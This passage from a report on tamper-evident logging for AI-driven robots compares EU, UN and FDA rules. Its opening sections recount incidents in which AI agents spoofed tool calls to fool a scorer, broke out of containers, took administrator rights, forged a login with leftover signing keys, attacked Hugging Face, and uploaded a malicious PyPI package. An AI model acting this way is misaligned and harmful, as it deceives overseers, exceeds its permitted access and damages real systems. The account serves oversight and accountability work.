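The logs were hard to read because the agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and deciphered most of the hidden commands. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A robot maker that plans to use an AI model after an accident should test in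 advance whether the model will accept the material.

OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

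At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had spoofed, so that the transcript listed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. All the spoofing that METR found was small and obvious, but METR could not rule out subtler spoofing that it had missed.

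The records also had gaps. To estimate their size, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Resets of the agents' computers had wiped some of the rest. Investigators rarely measure how complete their records are, and these investigators could do so only because the message board served as a second record.

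Hugging Face, which saw mainly commands, believed the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, but METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. A recorder on the warehouse robot's actuator bus would leave the same uncertainty about motive. Reasoning text isn't a reliable guide to motive either, but in this case it changed the explanation.

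OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July the agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it and could have edited it. METR thinks they probably did not, because it saw no successful edits and little reason for the agents to make any. Hourly anchors with an outside witness would have shown whether any message anchored before the agents gained those rights was later changed.

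The spoofed commands needed a different remedy. The agents had broken out of their containers, the closed-off areas in which they ran, and replaced part of the software that carried out their commands. Attestation at start-up would have missed this because the change came later. An outside ledger like the one in the coding experiments could have caught it, but only if the ledger ran on a computer that the agents couldn't break into. The robot's main computer should therefore not be able to change the software of the safety controller that records the bus commands.

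In a separate test, another OpenAI model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create an administrator login, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The key was unrelated to boot images, but a robot maker's signing key would be just as useful to an agent that found it, which is another reason to keep it offline.

METR's investigation was more independent than a company's report about itself, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it values at about $400,000. It used these models to read most of the transcripts, and they made mistakes, such as missing a case of spoofing by the agent that had started the message board when they searched for spoofing.

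### Transcripts that nobody had read

A complete log is of little use until somebody reads it. After the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its Claude models might have reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during an exercise. In each, the instructions said there was no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment.

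In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth incident in them. The incident dated from January, so the evidence had been in storage for about seven months. Anthropic attributes the omission to relying on an AI agent for the search, which it did because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

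It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The searches covered different files, and better sealing of individual transcripts would not have changed that. If the system that starts the tests had kept an independent, numbered list of every run, a program could have compared it with the list of transcripts searched and reported the missing ones. A network gateway outside the test environment would have been better still, since any connection to a public address during a supposedly offline test is suspicious whatever the transcript contains. Blocking the connection is the actual fix, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all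 four incidents.

Someone who reads the right transcript can still be misled by trusting the model's explanation. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first thought the model believed this. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the model had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real, and said that it should not have relied on the model's word.

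A new monitoring program that reads the model's reasoning would also have missed this incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw only the output of each command, without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to recognise a real system. An investigator of a robot accident could copy this approach by judging the camera images and bus commands before reading the model's explanation.

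Warnings can also reach the right people without leading to action. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. A company that adds a log should also decide who reads its alerts and who has the authority to stop the machine.

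### Why the cases give no rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and often how. The Volkswagen case showed that a large manufacturer can sign software that cheats. But the number of known cases is a poor guide to how common such failures are, because cases come to light only when some evidence survives. The Florida plaintiffs got their snapshot because the highway patrol had kept a damaged computer for five years. If the patrol had thrown the computer away, the case might have gone to trial without the snapshot, and nobody would cite it as an example of missing data.

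Companies that search their records for incidents and publish what they find also supply more cases than companies that do neither. Anthropic's four incidents are known because it did both, so the count is not a reason to rank it below a company that has reported none.

Turning a count of failures into a rate requires a suitable total to divide by. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of the 141,000 transcripts in the first search. All four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of 481 million transcripts. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same events. Neither is the chance that Claude will attack a real system, since many of the 481 million transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking, and all the incidents happened in tests from a single outside company. METR's 7% has a similar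 limit because it describes agents that had already joined one message board, and METR's remit did not include whether their behaviour fits a wider pattern.

To estimate how often robot logs are false, a regulator would need a list of all accidents, including those in which the company's log looks harmless. It could draw a random sample, obtain a second record of each accident from a ceiling camera or a bus recorder, and count how often that record disagrees with the company's log. The sample needs to be random because investigators who pick suspicious accidents will overestimate the rate, and companies that pick their own will probably underestimate it.

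## What laws and standards require, and what compliance shows

Europe's outgoing machinery law doesn't require manufacturers to build robots that keep logs. Its replacement will require logs, at least of software changes, from January 2027. Other rules apply to cars, medical devices and high-risk AI. None of these rules requires a hash-chained log or an outside anchor.

### Machinery law from 2027

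The replacement is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation for short. It covers most industrial machines, including the example robot, but not cars, aircraft or ships. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III deals with corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate changes to a machine's software and data. It sets these duties:

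- The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which compliance with the safety requirements depends, and protect them "adequately".
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs in order to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or illegitimate.
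- The machine must collect similar evidence about hardware that gives access to critical software.

The words "legitimate or illegitimate" cover the operator. If the warehouse company edits a configuration file to double the robot's speed, the robot has to record the change, even though the company owns the robot. Section 1.2.1 is narrower because it requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts "from third parties", which on a natural reading excludes the company. The manufacturer therefore has to make the company's tampering visible but may not have to prevent it.

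Signed boot is one way to protect software adequately, but the Regulation doesn't mention it. A version number on a screen might satisfy the duty to show which software is installed. An intruder who replaced the software could make it display the old number, whereas attestation would reveal the replacement.

Section 1.2.1 also requires the tracing log, which lists interventions and the versions of safety software, to cover the five years after each upload. It requires machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy to record data on how their software-based safety systems make decisions, and to keep that data for one year.

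The one-year rule may not apply to the example robot. Its weights are fixed in the sealed image, so the manufacturer could argue that nothing in it evolves. Even if the rule applies, it covers safety systems, and the robot's safety system is arguably the separate controller, which doesn't run the model. The record might then include every time the controller cut the power, but nothing about why the model drove the robot into the aisle.

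With monthly updates, the five-year log would hold about 60 entries, as many as the harness writes in six seconds. An investigator could use it to learn whether somebody changed the software before an accident, but not what the robot did. The record could also expire before it is needed. If the robot's last update was in February 2027 and it injures someone in 2033, nobody would still be required to keep the record of that update. Keeping records for one year is even less adequate for a lawsuit, since the plaintiffs in the Florida Tesla case recovered their data five years after the crash.

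Both records are "exclusively" for demonstrating that the machine conforms to the Annex, and a national authority must first make a reasoned request for them. This provision gives the injured worker and the insurer no right to them. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer the worker is suing to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. But the manufacturer can disclose only the evidence it has, and the warehouse company usually holds the log.

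### A fixed date without a finished standard

The Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. In January 2026, CECIMO, which represents machine tool makers, asked the European Commission to postpone section 1.1.9 and the five-year log. Its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) said that the requirements were unclear and that the relevant standards would not arrive until late 2026. According to IBF Solutions, which sells machine safety services, the industry wanted to wait until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, starts to apply. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the delay.

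In July 2026 the EU amended three articles of the Machinery Regulation without changing the date it starts to apply. On 5 October, Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) reported that the Cypriot labour inspectorate still expected the Regulation to apply in January 2027. The inspectorate gave the date as the 14th, which a 2023 correction to the law had changed. A further proposal in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) would amend the Regulation's rules on digitalisation and on common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when no suitable standard exists.

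The industry's complaint about standards was partly justified. A manufacturer doesn't have to follow a European standard, but once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the corresponding requirements. EN 50742 is meant to be that standard for section 1.1.9. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, sent out the draft, prEN 50742 (*Safety of machinery*, 2026), for comment in December 2025. Comments closed on 27 February 2026, and the standard was still unpublished in June. Without it, a manufacturer has to decide for itself what "adequately" means and defend that decision to an authority later.

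### From checksums to signed boot

The draft defines four security levels, and the designer chooses one for each safety function based on how much the function reduces risk and how easily an attack could succeed. The designer may not justify a lower level by arguing that nobody would want to attack the machine, because CENELEC considers that impossible to predict.

| Level | When it applies | Check on safety software | Check on the boot process |
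|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The safety system is completely isolated | None | None |
| 1 | Low attack potential | At start-up, for example with a checksum | At start-up, for example with a checksum |
| 2 | Moderate attack potential | At start-up and periodically, for example with a checksum | At start-up |
| 3 | Significant or critical attack potential, such as an internet connection | Cryptographic, at start-up and periodically during operation | Signed boot, with a safe state or a return to an earlier version after a failure |

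A checksum detects accidental damage, but an intruder who changes the software can compute a new one. Level 2 partly makes up for this by requiring a signature check or something equivalent when new software is installed. Only level 3 requires signed boot. The example robot would probably need level 3 if it receives its updates over the internet.

At that level the draft goes beyond signed boot by requiring the machine to repeat the cryptographic check "periodically" while it is running. The draft doesn't define that word or specify whether the check must cover the copy in working memory. A manufacturer might comply by checking the file on the storage chip once a day, which would miss the bits flipped in the GPUHammer experiments.

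The machine must log changes to its safety settings and safety software, and a few related changes, such as those to the software that displays safety instructions. Each entry must include the type of change and a timestamp, restart count or other marker of its order. If the log is in a binary format, the manufacturer should document the format so that anyone, including an outside investigator, can write a program to read it. The designer may use physical evidence, such as a broken seal, where digital evidence isn't reasonably practicable.

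The draft is much vaguer about protecting the log. Logs must be "properly secured", and deletion must follow "an authorized procedure", but the draft doesn't mention hash chains or anchors, or specify who authorises a deletion. The log may be stored inside the machine or on a separate drive. If the warehouse company owns that drive and controls the procedure, it can authorise itself to delete the log. The machine must record the deletion, but the company may control that record too.

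Manufacturers can instead follow selected requirements from IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. The selection covers the integrity of the boot process and five years of storage for audit records, but omits requirement 3.9, under which a system must protect audit information from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. The omission looks like an oversight, and CENELEC can still correct it in the final text.

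### AI in machinery and in medical devices

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those in products that already have their own safety laws. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, explains that products listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I must meet these requirements as well as their own product law. For products in Section B, the EU adds AI requirements to the product law instead.

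*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain in Section A, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, while motor vehicles are in Section B. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the same date for the start of the high-risk duties for medical devices.

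*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German workplace safety standards body KAN, describes the change for machinery as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change with the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article warns of two years in which machinery has no equivalent AI rules.

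This overstates the effect of moving machinery to Section B. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for Section A products from August 2027 to August 2028, so a forklift would have had no such duties until that date in either section. The greater danger is that the delegated acts will be late or weak.

The new machinery rules may also leave a gap in who must keep logs. The European Union lists the parts of the AI Act that these rules must reflect, including Article 12 on logging, Article 19 on how long providers keep logs, and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents. The list doesn't include Article 26, which requires the organisation using an AI system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A hospital will have that duty for a high-risk AI system in a medical device, but a company using a warehouse robot won't have it unless the EU adds it elsewhere.

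The robot's model might not count as high-risk. Under the new definition, a safety component includes anything whose failure endangers people, which would cover a model that steers a heavy vehicle around them. But the Act's high-risk category also depends on whether product law requires an independent assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for certain self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A maker that leaves the safety functions to a simple separate controller could argue that its robot needs no such assessment. The controller makes the robot safer, but it could also exempt the maker from logging what the model does.

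The rules for medical devices aren't final either. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 12. Older designs are largely exempt. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of an AI-controlled infusion pump in July 2028, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting the new duties, provided the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

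### Logging under Article 12

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the user during operation. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

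Article 12 names no cryptographic method and doesn't mention tampering with logs, so a provider could satisfy its wording with an ordinary text file that any administrator can edit. Article 15 requires a system to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance, and lists poisoned training data and hostile inputs among the threats. It addresses faults that signed boot can't detect, but it concerns the system more than its records.

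Standards could fill in the detail. ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, on logging events in AI systems. It describes logging capabilities and a common structure for the logged information, for use with a risk management system. A common structure would make it easier to compare two logs of the same accident, but it would not ensure that either log is accurate.

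### Cars that record who was driving

The EU, Japan and many other countries apply United Nations vehicle regulations. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life and to equip their vehicles to detect attacks and provide data for investigating them. Regulation No. 156 requires them to protect the authenticity and integrity of software updates. Both have applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

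Regulation No. 156 also provides for a software identification number that an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port. The carmaker must protect this number against unauthorised changes. An inspector can compare it with the approved version without asking the carmaker for a log, though the number still comes from the car itself.

Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. A car with such a system must have a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity, and the carmaker must protect it against manipulation such as erasure.

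Because the regulation lists the events, a test laboratory can cause each one on a track and check that the recorder logs it. But the list is short and mainly meant to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. A recorder like this in the Cruise taxi could have shown when the car began to pull over, but not that a woman was underneath it. The UN's vehicle forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for driverless systems, which have no driver to hand control to and so need a fuller record.

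### Medical devices in the United States

Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for dealing with security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its cybersecurity guidance what it expects in an application. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it has to convince the FDA that another approach works as well.

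The guidance is more specific about software than any of the European laws. It recommends that devices verify that their software is authentic before running it, accept only cryptographically authenticated updates, and protect version numbers as well as the software itself. An infusion pump built this way would have signed boot and some defence against attempts to reinstall old, flawed versions.

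The FDA recommends that devices detect and record security events and that manufacturers provide a way to store log files off the device. Storing the logs on another computer does little to stop a hospital from hiding a mistake if the hospital owns that computer too. The guidance also mainly covers security events, so the security log may not show that a pump's model calculated a wrong dose from correct data.

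### AI chips in data centres

AI chips in data centres don't injure anyone directly, and the rules proposed for them have aims other than preventing injury. In 2024, the research institute RAND defined five security levels for AI models. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable states. A May 2026 draft standard for SL5 includes boot integrity requirements, mainly to keep attackers from stealing model weights.

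Other proposals would use signed firmware to check whether companies respect limits on AI training. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could occasionally record a hash of the weights held in their memory. Inspectors would later compare these hashes with the developer's account of its training. The chip would have to refuse altered firmware, since otherwise the developer could switch off the recording. Shavit acknowledged that parts of the scheme needed further research, including a reliable way to prove that a particular training run produced particular weights. Inspectors would also need to know which chips exist and where they are. The enclosures that Petrie and Aarne propose would make the firmware harder to attack.

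### Which protections the rules demand

The table sorts the main rules by whether they demand unchanged software, unchanged records, complete records or access for an outsider.

| Rule | Unchanged software | Unchanged records | Complete records | Access for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | "Adequate" protection | No explicit rule for logs | Software changes, and safety decisions in some machines | National authority, on reasoned request |
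| prEN 50742 (draft) | Signed boot at level 3 | "Properly secured" logs | Listed kinds of software change | Readable format, but no right to a copy |
| AI Act | Resilience against tampering | No explicit rule for logs | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | National authority, on reasoned request |
| UN vehicle regulations | Protected updates | Protection against manipulation | A fixed list of driving events | Version readable at the diagnostic port, other data under national law |
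| FDA guidance | Authentication before software runs | Log files stored off the device | Security events | No right for patients |

All five address unchanged software in some form. None requires a record that the audited party doesn't write, though Zhao proves that an investigator needs one to establish completeness. The UN regulations come closest to imposing a testable duty, but only because their list of events is short.

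If the robot breaks a worker's foot in March 2027 and the manufacturer has complied with every requirement in force, the labour inspectorate can find out which software versions the robot received and when somebody changed its settings. It may also be able to see when the safety controller intervened. The law doesn't guarantee that any record exists of what the camera detected or what the model decided. If the harness kept one, the law doesn't guarantee that the company has left it unchanged.

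### Leaving the method open

Legislators have good reasons not to name a cryptographic method in a law. If a law required RSA signatures and a quantum computer broke them, manufacturers would have to keep using them until the law was changed. Standards are easier to revise, and the draft standard for machinery only advises designers to choose state-of-the-art algorithms.

Machines also differ too much for a single rule. Signed boot does little for a saw whose safety system has no outside connection, but a lot for a robot connected to the internet. Cryptographic checks take time too, and delaying an emergency stop could injure someone. The draft therefore tells designers to make sure that security measures don't dangerously slow a safety function. CECIMO argues that the burden falls especially on small manufacturers, for whom a mandatory design could be expensive.

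But these arguments only support leaving the method open, and the rules also leave open who holds the record. Under the Machinery Regulation and the draft standard, the warehouse company, which has the most to lose from the log, may have the only copy. A reasoned request doesn't help the inspectorate if the company has rewritten the log and there is no anchor to compare it with.

Lawmakers could fix this by requiring that someone outside the operator's control be able to detect the change or deletion of any entry more than, say, an hour old. The law would not need to specify an algorithm. A manufacturer could comply with anchors, a full copy held by an insurer, or a method not yet invented. A test laboratory could check compliance by altering an old entry and seeing whether the outside party detects the change.

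Each anchor consists of a hash and an entry count and takes up about 40 bytes, so sending one an hour would produce only about 350 kilobytes per robot each year. It would be harder to find someone to receive the anchors for the life of the machine and report when they stop arriving. Labour inspectorates would need staff and computers for this, while an insurer might lose interest when the policy ends.
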